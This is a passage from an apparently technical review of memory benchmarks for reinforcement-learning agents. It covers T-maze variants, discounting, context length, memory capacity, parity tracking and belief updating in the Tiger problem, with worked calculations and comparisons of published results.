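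In the Active T-Maze, the oracle is one step to the left of the start, so the agent has to go and look at the cue. With T = 6, the junction is now four moves to the right of the oracle, and the schedule leaves time for the detour. The two sensible first moves lead to these rewards:

| First move | Steps 1 to 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Left, to the oracle | 0 each | 1 |
| Right, towards the junction | 0 each | 1 or 0, with equal probability |

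For the first five steps, an agent that has seen the cue earns the same reward as one that hasn't. Going left earns more only at step 6, by 0.5 on average, so moving the oracle by one step has raised the credit assignment length from 1 to T. The memory requirement hardly changes, because the agent sees the cue only one step later than before.

### The 2023 results

Ni and colleagues compared an LSTM with a transformer. They trained both with DDQN, a version of DQN that chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with another to reduce overestimates. They tried each model with one, two and four layers, set the context length to the whole episode, and averaged the results over ten seeds.

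Ni and colleagues also reduced the share of random actions to 1/T, which made the agents explore less in longer corridors. Because one wrong step ruins the episode, an agent that acts at random on 5 per cent of steps would almost never finish a corridor of 1,500 steps. With the share at 1/T, the probability of an episode with no random action is (1 − 1/T)ᵀ, or about 37 per cent for any long corridor.

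In the Passive T-Maze, the transformers solved every length from 50 to 1,500. The LSTMs started to fail at 250, where their return fell below 0.5. An agent that forgets the cue can still walk to the junction and average 0.5 by guessing, so these LSTM agents must also have failed to walk down the corridor reliably. The result therefore reflects a broader difficulty in training them on long episodes.

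In the Active T-Maze, both kinds of agent failed at a length of 250. The transformers did better than the LSTMs at about 100, and extra layers helped up to that length but not beyond it. Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment is the bottleneck. The same transformers had already shown enough memory in the passive version, and their returns above 0 showed that they could reach the junction. Results on Key-to-Door, where the agent has to pick up a key early on, collects apples for a while and then needs the key to open a door, support this conclusion. The task requires little memory, but both kinds of agent still struggled at a length of 250.

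Exploration may also have played a part. Ni and colleagues argue that the penalties in the corridor leave little to explore, but this is less true of visiting the oracle than of walking to the junction. If an agent's early estimates happen to favour going right, then at T = 250, once the share of random actions has fallen to 1/250, its first move is a random step to the left in only one episode in 1,000. That is about four visits to the oracle in the 4,000 episodes listed for this maze. An experiment could separate the two explanations by forcing the agent to visit the oracle in a fixed share of episodes.

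### How discounting affects the test

The formal versions of the mazes have no discounting, but Ni and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99. With that factor, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of its full value.

This hardly matters in the Passive T-Maze, because immediate penalties teach the agent to walk right, and at the junction the reward for turning correctly is only one step away. An agent can therefore solve a corridor of 1,500 steps even though the final reward is worth almost nothing at the start.

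In the Active T-Maze, the final reward is the only reason to visit the oracle. Without discounting, the visit is worth 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value at the start is 0.5 × 0.99ᵀ⁻¹:

| T | Value of visiting the oracle at γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 250 | 0.041 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.0033 | 0.30 |

The visit remains the best choice at every length, but the agent has to detect a difference of 0.04 between two estimates at length 250, and a difference of 0.003 at length 500. Small errors in the network can hide differences this small, so part of the failure at 250 may come from the discount factor. Raising γ to 0.999 would test this, although higher discount factors often make training less stable.

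In other tasks, discounting can change which policy is best. If visiting the oracle carried a penalty of 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.99 would do better to skip it at T = 500, because the cue would add only 0.0033 to its expected discounted return. Its low undiscounted score would then not measure its ability to assign credit.

### Cues inside and beyond the context

Ni and colleagues gave their transformers a context as long as the episode, so the cue stayed in their input. The transformers had to learn to find one important observation among 1,500, but they never had to remember anything that was no longer in the context.

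Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, base their definitions of memory on this difference. They compare the agent's context length K with the correlation horizon ξ of the task, which is

ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

where t_e is the step at which an event begins, Δt is how long it lasts, and t_r is the step at which the agent needs it. If the cue appears at step 0 and is gone by the next step, then Δt = 0, and an agent that turns at step 20 faces a correlation horizon of 21. If the cue stays visible until step 3, the horizon is 18.

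The task tests what Cherepanov and colleagues call short-term memory if ξ ≤ K, because the cue is still in the agent's context, and long-term memory if ξ > K, because it no longer is. The distinction therefore depends on the agent. Recalling a cue from 1,500 steps ago requires only short-term memory in a transformer with a context of 1,500. A recurrent network takes in one step at a time, so recalling a cue from even the previous step requires long-term memory.

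*Decision Titan* (2026) includes about the smallest possible test of the difference. Its T-maze has a correlation horizon of 6, and the agents have a context length of 5. A Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, failed because the cue was one step outside its context. Decision Titan, which adds a memory that keeps learning while the agent acts, solved the maze.

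When a task mixes horizons, its average score can hide a lack of long-term memory. Cherepanov and colleagues ran a transformer agent on MiniGrid-Memory with context lengths of 22 and 14. The agent did well with either context length when the horizon varied between 7 and 22, but it failed with a context length of 14 when they fixed the horizon at 22.

To test long-term memory alone, the context has to be shorter than the shortest horizon in the task. For example, suppose the horizons are spread evenly from 7 to 22. An agent with a context of 14 can see the cue in half of the mazes and guesses correctly in half of the others, so it succeeds about 75 per cent of the time with no long-term memory.

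Cherepanov and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer and an LSTM to imitate correct behaviour in T-mazes of various lengths, then tested them on longer ones. The Decision Transformer succeeded only up to the lengths it had trained on. The LSTM carried the cue well beyond its training lengths but was harder to train on long corridors. At a training length of 300, it succeeded 87 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for the Decision Transformer, and its performance collapsed at training lengths of 600 and 900. The LSTM is therefore better at retaining a cue once it has learned to, while the transformer is better at learning from long episodes.

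Cherepanov and colleagues treat memory and credit assignment as a single ability to connect distant events. This simpler view doesn't explain why the Active T-Maze is hard. The passive and active versions have almost the same correlation horizon, yet the transformers solved the passive version at a length of 1,500 and failed the active version at 250.

### Longer mazes since 2023

*AMAGO* (2023) extended the passive result to corridors of up to 10,000 steps by using reinforcement learning to train a transformer whose context covered the whole episode. Longer corridors would have exceeded the graphics processor's memory. Before training, the researchers had to adjust the task. They note that in very long corridors the standard rewards start to test exploration, because the agent has to make thousands of correct moves before it reaches the question about the cue.

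Agents that summarise the past have had more trouble learning such corridors. *Memo* (2025) tested a transformer that processes an episode in segments and passes only a summary of each segment to the next. The error at the junction has to travel back through every summary. The agent sometimes reached a perfect average reward but never kept it for three checkpoints in a row.

Newer results on the Active T-Maze are less clear-cut than those of 2023. In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran both mazes at lengths from 200 to 600. Their memory model converts each step into a list of numbers and adds it to a running total, so the cue's contribution never fades through repeated multiplication. It did well in both mazes at all lengths. A transformer solved the passive maze but earned less reward in the active one, as Ni and colleagues had found. But an LSTM kept up with the new model in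 the active maze until a length of 400, well past the point where LSTMs had failed in 2023.

This suggests that the 250-step limit came from the 2023 setup rather than from LSTMs or DDQN. It doesn't show that LSTMs have become better at credit assignment, because Hwang and colleagues allowed 80,000 training episodes, changed the observations and rewards, and reported the better of two runs instead of an average over ten.

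The longest corridors come from imitation learning, in which the agent learns to copy correct actions. In *ELMUR*, Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025) trained a transformer with a context of 10 steps on episodes of three segments. They then tested it on corridors of up to one million steps, and it made the correct turn every time, even when the cue was 100,000 context lengths back.

Each layer of ELMUR has a fixed number of memory slots. After every segment of 10 steps, the model writes to one slot in each layer. It fills the empty slots first. After that it updates the slot that has gone longest without a change:

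new contents = λ × candidate + (1 − λ) × old contents

A slot's contents stay the same until its turn to be updated. With 8 slots, segments of 10 steps and λ = 0.1, for example, each slot is updated once every 80 steps, and the direct contribution of its old contents halves after 6.6 updates, or about 530 steps. By this calculation, almost nothing of the cue would remain after a million steps.

ELMUR can do much better than this, and Cherepanov and colleagues describe the formula as a conservative lower bound. The model computes each candidate partly from the slot's old contents, so an update can write the cue back instead of erasing it. At λ = 0, a full slot never changes. The model also caps the age it assigns to each slot, so beyond that cap an older cue looks no different from a more recent one.

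The corridor also makes the task easier because every stretch of it is the same. If the model can get through one more segment without disturbing its memory of the cue, it can do so again and again. The million-step result therefore shows that the memory is extremely stable when nothing new needs storing. In the Endless T-Maze of *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, each corridor has a new cue.

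ELMUR's result also isn't comparable with the 1,500 steps of Ni and colleagues or the 10,000 of *AMAGO*, because those agents had to discover the correct behaviour from rewards, while ELMUR learned from examples of it. ELMUR therefore didn't have to explore or work out which of its actions had earned the reward, and discounting played no role.

An agent that learns by imitation must still learn what to store. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) trained small recurrent networks to copy an expert in T-mazes with corridors of up to 80 steps, using eight seeds for each setting. It also checked whether the network's memory held the cue at every step, so that a lucky turn at the junction would not count as a success. Holding the cue was harder to learn in longer corridors, even though the expert always showed the correct turn.

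## How much must be remembered, overwritten or transformed

In the T-mazes described so far, the agent has to remember which of two cues it saw. The cue never changes, and designers vary only how long the agent must remember it. Memory tasks can also test capacity, rewriting and transformation. Capacity is the number of different memory contents an agent must be able to tell apart, which is 2 for a left/right cue and 16 for a cue that points to one of 16 doors. A task requires rewriting if a new cue replaces the old one, and transformation if a later observation changes what the old cue means, as when a sign halfway along the corridor reads "turn the other way".

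### Capacity

One task in bsuite, memory bits, tests capacity. Osband and colleagues keep the corridor at a length of 2 and vary the number of bits in the cue from 1 to 100. At the end, the agent has to report one of the bits, chosen at random. It can't know in advance which one, so perfect play with n bits requires telling 2ⁿ cues apart. An agent that stores only some of the bits can still do better than chance. With 5 bits out of 10, it knows the answer half the time and guesses right in half of the other cases, so it succeeds 75 per cent of the time. With 5 bits out of 100, it succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. As in the memory length task, only the agent with a recurrent network beat random play.

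*POPGym* (2023), a collection of 15 partially observable tasks, includes a harder test called Autoencode, in which the agent watches a shuffled deck one card at a time and then has to output the cards in the same order. A deck of 52 different cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so a perfect agent needs about 226 bits of memory. With a larger deck, the agent also has to remember each card for longer, because it outputs each card about one deck's length after seeing it. An agent that succeeds with one deck and fails with two may have run out of capacity, or it may be unable to remember anything for 100 steps. Memory bits avoids this confound by keeping the corridor short.

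In Endless Mortar Mayhem, an environment from *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023), the number of commands to remember grows until the agent fails. It works like the party game "I packed my bag". Each round, the environment shows one new command, such as a move to a neighbouring tile, and the agent has to carry out all the commands shown so far. The environment shows each command only once, and a single mistake ends the episode.

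After about 300 million training steps, agents with a GRU executed 84 to 120 commands per episode. Agents with Transformer-XL, a transformer with a sliding window of stored activations, averaged 17. These totals appear to include repeats. If so, completing a list of n commands takes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 executions, so 120 executions correspond to a list of 15 commands, and 17 executions to a list of about 5. At 120 executions, the GRU agents would therefore remember about three times as many commands as the Transformer-XL agents, though they executed about seven times as many.

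The original version of the task has a fixed list of ten commands. Transformer-XL completed all ten when Pleines and colleagues also trained it to reconstruct its observations, while the GRU averaged between 4.2 and 6.2. One reason the results differ between versions may be that the endless version starts with a list of one command, so an agent can earn reward before it has learned to store much. Transformer-XL also did better in the endless version when Pleines and colleagues trained it to predict hidden facts about the environment, so its low score there doesn't come from a lack of capacity alone.

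### Keeping, replacing and changing a cue

*ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) defines rewriting and transformation by how an observation changes the target, the action that would currently be correct. Each observation maps the old target to a new one. If the map leaves every target unchanged, the agent only has to retain the target. If the new target is the same whatever the old one was, the agent has to rewrite its memory. Any other map requires transformation, which the paper calls experience fusion.

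| Observation in the corridor | If the target was left | If the target was right | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | left | right | retention |
| New cue, "left" | left | left | rewriting |
| "Turn the other way" | right | left | transformation |

An agent needs the old cue to transform it, but not to overwrite it. POPGym's Count Recall requires transformation at every step because the agent keeps a running count of each value it has seen, so a count of 3 becomes 4 and a count of 7 becomes 8.

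Shchendrigin and colleagues also prove a limit on what an agent can do with a given amount of memory. Suppose there are K equally likely targets, the agent's memory can take M different values, and its last observation carries no information about the target. If the agent always acts the same way for a given memory value, it can choose at most M different targets. It fails whenever the target is not among them. Each target comes up with probability 1/K, so

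probability of success ≤ min(1, M/K)

Randomising can't beat this, because a random choice only averages over fixed ones.

With K = 16, an agent without memory has M = 1 and succeeds at most 1 time in 16, or 6.25 per cent. One bit of memory gives M = 2 and a limit of 12.5 per cent. The agent can reach that limit by storing whether the target is among the first eight or the last eight and guessing within that half. Two bits raise the limit to 25 per cent and three raise it to 50 per cent. The agent needs four bits to succeed every time.

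The limit depends on the condition about the last observation, so it would not apply in the two-cell-wide corridor described earlier, where the agent's position could store the cue.

The limit is mainly useful for calculating floors. It rarely explains why a neural network fails, because even if each of an LSTM's 256 units could only be on or off, the network would have 2²⁵⁶ possible memory values. When an agent with this network fails with 16 targets, it has almost certainly failed to learn what to store.

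### Counting the states a chain of instructions needs

The mazes in *ALER* contain instructions called runes, which the agent crosses on its way to the junction. Invert swaps left and right. SkipNext cancels the next rune. ResetRules restores the original cue, RepeatPrev repeats the last rune that took effect, and NoOp does nothing.

To find out how much memory a set of runes requires, Shchendrigin and colleagues group together histories that an agent doesn't need to tell apart. Two histories belong in the same group if, whatever runes follow, the correct turn is the same for both. The number of groups is the number of memory states the agent needs.

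With Invert alone, the agent can treat "left cue, no rune" and "right cue, one Invert" as the same state, because the target is left in both and any further rune affects them equally. Two states are enough, since the agent can forget the original cue and remember only the current target. Once ResetRules is added, the agent must distinguish the two histories, because a reset leaves the first target at left but returns the second to right. It then has to remember both the original cue and the current target, which takes four states.

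With RepeatPrev, SkipNext and Invert together, the agent has to distinguish ten states. If no skip is pending, there are three cases, depending on whether RepeatPrev would do nothing, repeat a SkipNext or repeat an Invert. If a skip is pending, there are two, because a later RepeatPrev will act differently depending on whether SkipNext or RepeatPrev caused the skip. Each of these five cases can occur with either target.

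These counts assume that runes can appear in any number and order. In the actual mazes, a rune from this set appears at most once per episode, so the count falls from ten to six.

An agent can also use more states than the minimum by storing the cue unchanged, tracking the runes separately, and combining the two only at the junction. With Invert alone, this takes four states instead of two. Both methods lead to the same turns, so a perfect score doesn't show which one the agent has learned.

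### Endless T-Maze and Color-Cubes

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, which the same group published in January 2026, tests memory rewriting. Its Endless T-Maze joins several corridors end to end. A new cue appears at the first step of each corridor and applies only to the next junction. The reward is 1 for a correct turn, -1 for a wrong turn and -0.01 for each step. The agent succeeds only if it gets every turn right, so an agent that guesses succeeds half the time with one corridor, 1 time in 8 with three and about 1 time in 1,000 with ten.

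The researchers compared an LSTM with three newer memory models. GTrXL is a transformer with added gates that stabilise its training. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores traces of past steps that fade exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) keeps a matrix and strengthens or weakens its entries at each step. The table gives success rates for corridors of up to ten steps. The last column, for the state-space model S5, comes from *ALER*, which appeared in October.

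| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | GTrXL | FFM | SHM | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Always 10 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Always 10 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
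| Random, up to 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The LSTM scored 1.00 in 13 of the 16 settings, which include shorter corridors. FFM did well when every corridor had the same length, but its score fell sharply when lengths varied, even though the random-length corridors were shorter on average. The difficulty must therefore come from the unpredictable timing.

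The January paper attributes the LSTM's success to its gates, which learn when to clear old contents. In another comparison, a plain recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few settings, a GRU did better, and the LSTM performed best when the corridor length changed. The paper concludes that classic recurrent models rewrite their memory more flexibly than modern structured memories and transformers.

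The transformer, GTrXL, scored about 0.5 with a single corridor, where there is nothing to rewrite, so it had not learned to keep even one cue. Its low scores with more corridors therefore can't show that it is bad at rewriting in particular. The paper suggests that sparse rewards made GTrXL's training unstable.

Color-Cubes, the paper's second environment, is more demanding. The agent has to reach a cube of a given colour on a 5 × 5 grid, and other cubes may teleport while it moves. It sees the colours only at the start of each phase and after a teleport. In the hardest version, it doesn't see the colours after a teleport, so it has to infer which cube moved by noticing which place is now empty.

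With one cube and one phase, GTrXL, FFM and SHM all scored 1.00, and the LSTM scored 0.52. With three cubes and three phases, every agent scored 0. We can't learn much about rewriting from this drop, because the harder version changes several things at once. The number of possible cube arrangements rises from 25 to 13,800 (25 × 24 × 23), and the agent must complete three searches instead of one. Testing the agents with three cubes that never teleport would show whether they could remember the cubes' positions at all.

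### What the October results change

An adaptive forget gate is not necessary for the Endless T-Maze. Zhao and colleagues class S5 as time-invariant, meaning that it applies the same linear rule to its stored contents at every step, and it has no gate that clears them when a new cue arrives. It still scored 1.00 in 14 of the 16 settings and 0.80 in the other two, both of which have a single corridor.

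A linear memory can replace a cue by letting it fade. Suppose the memory is a single number that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step, and each cue adds +1 for left or −1 for right. If a ten-step corridor follows each cue, the newest cue contributes 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, at the end of its corridor. All the earlier cues together can contribute at most 0.19, so the sign of the number always matches the newest cue.

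This works for any decay factor λ if λ raised to the corridor length is below ½. Random lengths make it harder. If some corridors are only two steps long, λ has to be below about 0.71 to keep several recent cues from together outweighing the newest one. But with λ = 0.7, only 0.03 of a cue is left after ten steps, a signal 12 times weaker than before. This may partly explain why FFM failed with random lengths. S5 has better ways to handle them, because it has many components that can fade at different rates and nonlinear layers to combine them.

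Being able to erase memory explicitly is not enough either. *ALER* also tested a differentiable neural computer, an older design that can erase and overwrite individual memory locations. This model scored 1.00 with a single corridor of fixed length and at most 0.02 in every other setting.

The January conclusion holds for the models in that comparison but not for modern architectures in general. Even the ranking within the comparison may depend on how the models were trained. The January agents, whose scores *ALER* reuses, trained for 2 million steps, while S5 trained for 6 million with newly tuned settings.

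*ALER* introduces an agent of the same name that combines an LSTM with ten memory slots. At each step the agent writes mostly to one slot, and a learned gate mixes what the agent reads from the slots with the LSTM's state. It scored 1.00 in 15 of the 16 settings and 0.82 in the other. The slots seem to help most in corridors longer than those in training. After training on corridors of length 10, ALER succeeded every time at length 30, whereas the LSTM baseline's success rate fell below 0.5 at length 20 and to zero at 30.

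### The Rune-Mazes

Rune T-Maze tests transformation. The agent sees a left or right cue at the start of a ten-step corridor, and each rune in the set appears at a random position with probability 0.8. The agent trains on each set of runes separately.

A fair baseline for this maze is the score of an agent that remembers the cue but ignores the runes. With Invert alone, the rune appears in 80 per cent of episodes, so an agent that always turns the opposite way from the cue succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The third column below gives this baseline for the other sets.

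| Runes | Memory states | Cue only | LSTM | GTrXL | FFM | SHM | S5 and ALER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| NoOp, Invert | 2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| SkipNext, Invert | 4 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Three Inverts, ResetRules | 4 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| RepeatPrev, SkipNext, Invert | 10 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

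Shchendrigin and colleagues point out that FFM and SHM do worse on the sets that need more memory states. The evidence is convincing for FFM, whose score falls from perfect to just above the floor. SHM never clearly beats the floor, and its score drops mainly because the floor drops.

The LSTM scored 1.00 on a set that needs four states but only 0.78 on one that needs two. An agent that always turned against the cue would also score about 0.78, and the five training runs hardly differed from one another, so the LSTM agents had probably all settled on this shortcut. With SkipNext in the corridor, the shortcut earns only about half the reward, and the LSTM learned the full rule. A designer could remove the shortcut by having Invert appear in half of the episodes.

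GTrXL did well throughout, although in January it had scored 0.43 in a single corridor of the same length. It can therefore hold a cue for ten steps and transform it, so the January failure came from its training or the setup of that environment, not from a general inability of transformers to update what they remember.

Rune Multi-Corridor requires more memory capacity by replacing the two turns with 4, 8 or 16 branches. With 4 branches and no rune, the LSTM and ALER scored 1.00 and S5 scored 0.55. With 8 or 16 branches, no agent scored above 0.35. Many scored 0, which is worse than guessing, because they weren't choosing a branch at all.

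The rewards explain why. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01 and the episode stops after 20 steps, so an agent that never chooses loses 0.20. An agent that walks ten steps and guesses among 16 branches loses 0.975 on average. Choosing is better than never choosing only if the agent is right more than 45 per cent of the time. With 16 branches, the M/K limit means this requires at least 8 memory values, or three of the cue's four bits. An agent that uses only one or two bits does better by never choosing, so it has little incentive to keep trying. With 4 branches, one bit is enough to make choosing worthwhile. The failures at 8 and 16 branches are therefore weak evidence about memory capacity. Removing the penalty for a wrong choice would be a simple fix.

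A third environment puts the runes into a maze that the agent sees as an image. ALER beat the LSTM in eight of ten settings there, but neither agent scored above 0.69 on the three sets of runes that need four or more states.

### Parity and state tracking

If a corridor contains many Invert runes, the correct turn depends on their parity, meaning whether the agent has crossed an even or an odd number of them. A left cue still means left after 2, 4 or 40 inversions, but it means right after 3 or 41.

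Parity differs from remembering a cue because adding or removing one rune anywhere in the corridor changes the answer. The agent therefore can't solve the task by looking up a single important step.

A recurrent model can track the parity of the inversions so far by storing one number. The minimal model in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) starts this number at 1 and multiplies it by −1 at every inversion and by 1 at every other step, so the number is −1 after three inversions. A transformer keeps no running summary, so it has to compute the parity from the whole history each time.

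*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general by turning regular languages into reinforcement-learning tasks. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Parity is an example with two states. In each task, the agent sees one symbol per step and must accept or reject the string at an end marker, earning 1 if it is right. An agent that can solve every partially observable task must therefore recognise every regular language.

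Lu and colleagues then prove two limits on transformers. One concerns languages harder than parity, such as one they call SYM(5), in which each symbol rearranges five states. A transformer with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of computations in sequence, however long the input is. If a standard conjecture of complexity theory holds (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), this is not enough for SYM(5), and any such transformer whose width grows only polynomially with input length will fail at some length.

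The other limit does cover parity. Attention takes a weighted average over the steps, so changing one of n symbols changes the transformer's output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. But changing one symbol also switches the parity, so it has to reverse the agent's decision. If a small change in the transformer's output causes only a small change in the policy's output, the agent can't keep telling odd from even as the strings get longer.

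Lu and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in this argument. First, it applies to strings of unlimited length, so a transformer may still learn parity up to the longest episode in training. Second, an agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value does not respond smoothly, because a tiny difference between two estimates can reverse its choice. Earlier researchers had constructed a transformer that recognises parity in this way.

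Lu and colleagues used DQN to train a GPT-style transformer, an LSTM and a linear recurrent unit (LRU). All three learned short strings. On longer ones, the LSTM did best, followed by the LRU and then the transformer. The transformer did reasonably well on a language where it only had to compare the first symbol with the last. On parity, its internal states before the end marker reflected little more than the current symbol, so it seemed to do all the computation at the final step. DQN agents pick the highest-valued action, so the second proof doesn't strictly apply to them, and these experiments are separate evidence that parity is hard for transformers to learn.

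Lu and colleagues place most pure memory tasks in the easiest class, where transformers excel. They knew of no existing task with discrete states as hard as SYM(5). Tasks in which the agent must work out its position from its past moves fall between the two in difficulty.

They recommend the LRU as a compromise because it matched the transformer on the Passive T-Maze and was better at tracking states, but they note that it isn't guaranteed to recognise regular languages. According to *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025), a state-space model needs two properties to solve parity at any length. First, the factor that multiplies its memory must be able to take negative (or complex) values, because a positive factor can never flip a sign. Second, the factor must depend on the input, because a constant factor of −1 would flip the sign at every step,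 whether or not a rune appeared. The LRU lacks the second property, and the original version of Mamba, a popular state-space model, lacks the first because its factors are all non-negative.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) concludes more broadly that tracking an arbitrary state indefinitely requires computing one step after another. Recurrence is necessary for this but not sufficient, because any model that can process a whole sequence in parallel during training, even a recurrent one, is limited in how it can update its state.

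Zhao and colleagues show that, within that limit, a linear memory with one number per hidden state can reproduce the exact belief state if each action only rearranges the hidden states and the memory's update can depend on the action. The same idea works for Invert. The memory holds one number for left and one for right, and the rune swaps them. The swap matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the construction has both properties that parity requires.

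S5 lacks input-dependent factors, and GTrXL is a transformer, yet both did well in Rune T-Maze. This doesn't contradict the theory, because an episode there contains at most three Invert runes. A model can count the Invert runes and learn the correct turn for totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 separately. To find out whether it has learned parity, a researcher could train it with up to three Invert runes and then test it with thirty.

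## Noisy and incomplete observations of a hidden state

In the Rune-Mazes, the agent has to work out what the runes do to its cue, but everything it sees is accurate. In other tasks, a single observation can be wrong or incomplete. Researchers call all of these tasks partially observable, although the tasks make quite different demands on memory.

Sometimes the environment shows a fact once and then hides it, as Bakker's T-maze does with its cue. The agent has to remember that one fact.

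Sometimes the agent has to infer a quantity from how its observations change, such as a ball's velocity from its positions in successive video frames. If the ball is at 3.0 metres in one frame and 3.2 metres in the next, a tenth of a second later, it is moving at 2 metres per second. The two most recent frames are enough to calculate this, and older frames add no information.

Sometimes the agent's observations of the state are noisy. Suppose each position in the ball example has a random error of 0.1 metres. The velocity computed from two neighbouring frames then has an error of about 1.4 metres per second, which is nearly as large as the velocity. If the ball moves steadily, comparing frames a full second apart reduces the error to 0.14 metres per second. With noise, the agent therefore has to look further back and accumulate evidence instead of remembering one item.

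### Updating a belief

The exact way to add up evidence is to keep a belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues compute it with Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum over s gives the probability of each state s′ after the action, before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by P(o | s′, a) gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

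Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent starts in one of those three with equal probability and tries to move east. It moves east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, and stays where it is if it hits a wall. The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four squares. The agent then observes that it is not at the goal, which rules out the third square. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum of 0.667 gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the agent tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability that it is in the last square rises to 0.74, even though the two observations were identical.

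An agent that keeps only the most likely state, instead of the whole belief, can choose badly.

### The Tiger problem

In the Tiger problem, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the door with the reward gives +10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the environment places the tiger behind a random door again and the task continues.

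Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so only the observation changes the belief:

P(left) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

After a second sound on the left, it is

P(left) = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

If the agent believes with probability b that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door earns 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100 on average. This is −45 before any sound, −6.5 after one and about +6.7 after two. The tiger is most likely on the left after either one or two sounds, but the agent should listen again after one and open the right door after two, so it has to track how sure it is.

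In the tiger problem, each sound on the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound on the right divides them by the same number. Sounds from opposite sides therefore cancel, so three on the left and one on the right leave the agent with the same belief as two on the left. The agent needs to track only the difference between the two counts. In Kaelbling and colleagues' solution, the best policy is to listen until one side is ahead by two, so a counter with five values, from −2 to 2, is enough memory.

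If an agent doesn't combine evidence from multiple sounds, its best policy is to listen forever, for a reward of −1 per step, because opening a door after a single sound gives an average reward of −6.5.

### Accuracy as a difficulty parameter

Opening a door breaks even on average when the agent's belief that the door is safe is 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1. If listening is right only 60 per cent of the time, each sound changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. Hearing five more sounds from one side than from the other gives odds of 7.6 to 1 and an average payoff of −2.8. A lead of six gives 11.4 to 1 and +1.1, so the agent needs a lead of at least six to avoid an average loss.

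The agent has to listen far more than six times to get a lead of six sounds, because many sounds cancel each other out. With listening accuracy p, reaching a lead of k sounds takes an average of k(2b − 1)/(2p − 1) sounds, where b is the agent's final belief.

| Accuracy | Lead needed to break even | Belief at that lead | Average payoff of opening | Average number of sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
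| 0.85 | 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.96 | +6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 0.92 | +1.5 | 11.3 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.92 | +1.1 | 25.2 |

The best policy may be to listen even longer. At an accuracy of 0.65, Kaelbling and colleagues' agent listens until it has heard five more sounds from one side than the other, although a lead of four would be enough to break even. Listening again reduces the reward by only 1 and makes a penalty of 100 less likely.

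Designers can therefore adjust the difficulty by changing only the observation accuracy. The hidden state is still a single bit and the payoffs are the same, but at an accuracy of 0.60 the agent has to combine about ten times as many observations as at 0.85, and its counter needs 13 values instead of 5.

Lower accuracy also reduces the reward that the best policy can earn. Ignoring discounting, the best policy at 0.85 earns a long-run average of about 1.08 per step. At 0.60, the best policy waits for a lead of nine and still loses about 0.81 per step. An agent that listens forever loses 1 per step in both cases, so the best policy's advantage over it shrinks from 2.08 to 0.19 per step. An agent that fails at 0.60 may be unable to add up so much evidence, or it may have had too little to gain from learning to do so. A designer could check which by reducing the penalty for listening as accuracy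 falls. Above an accuracy of 0.9, an agent that listens once and then opens a door does better than one that listens forever, so part of the reward no longer depends on adding up evidence.

### RockSample: choosing when to look

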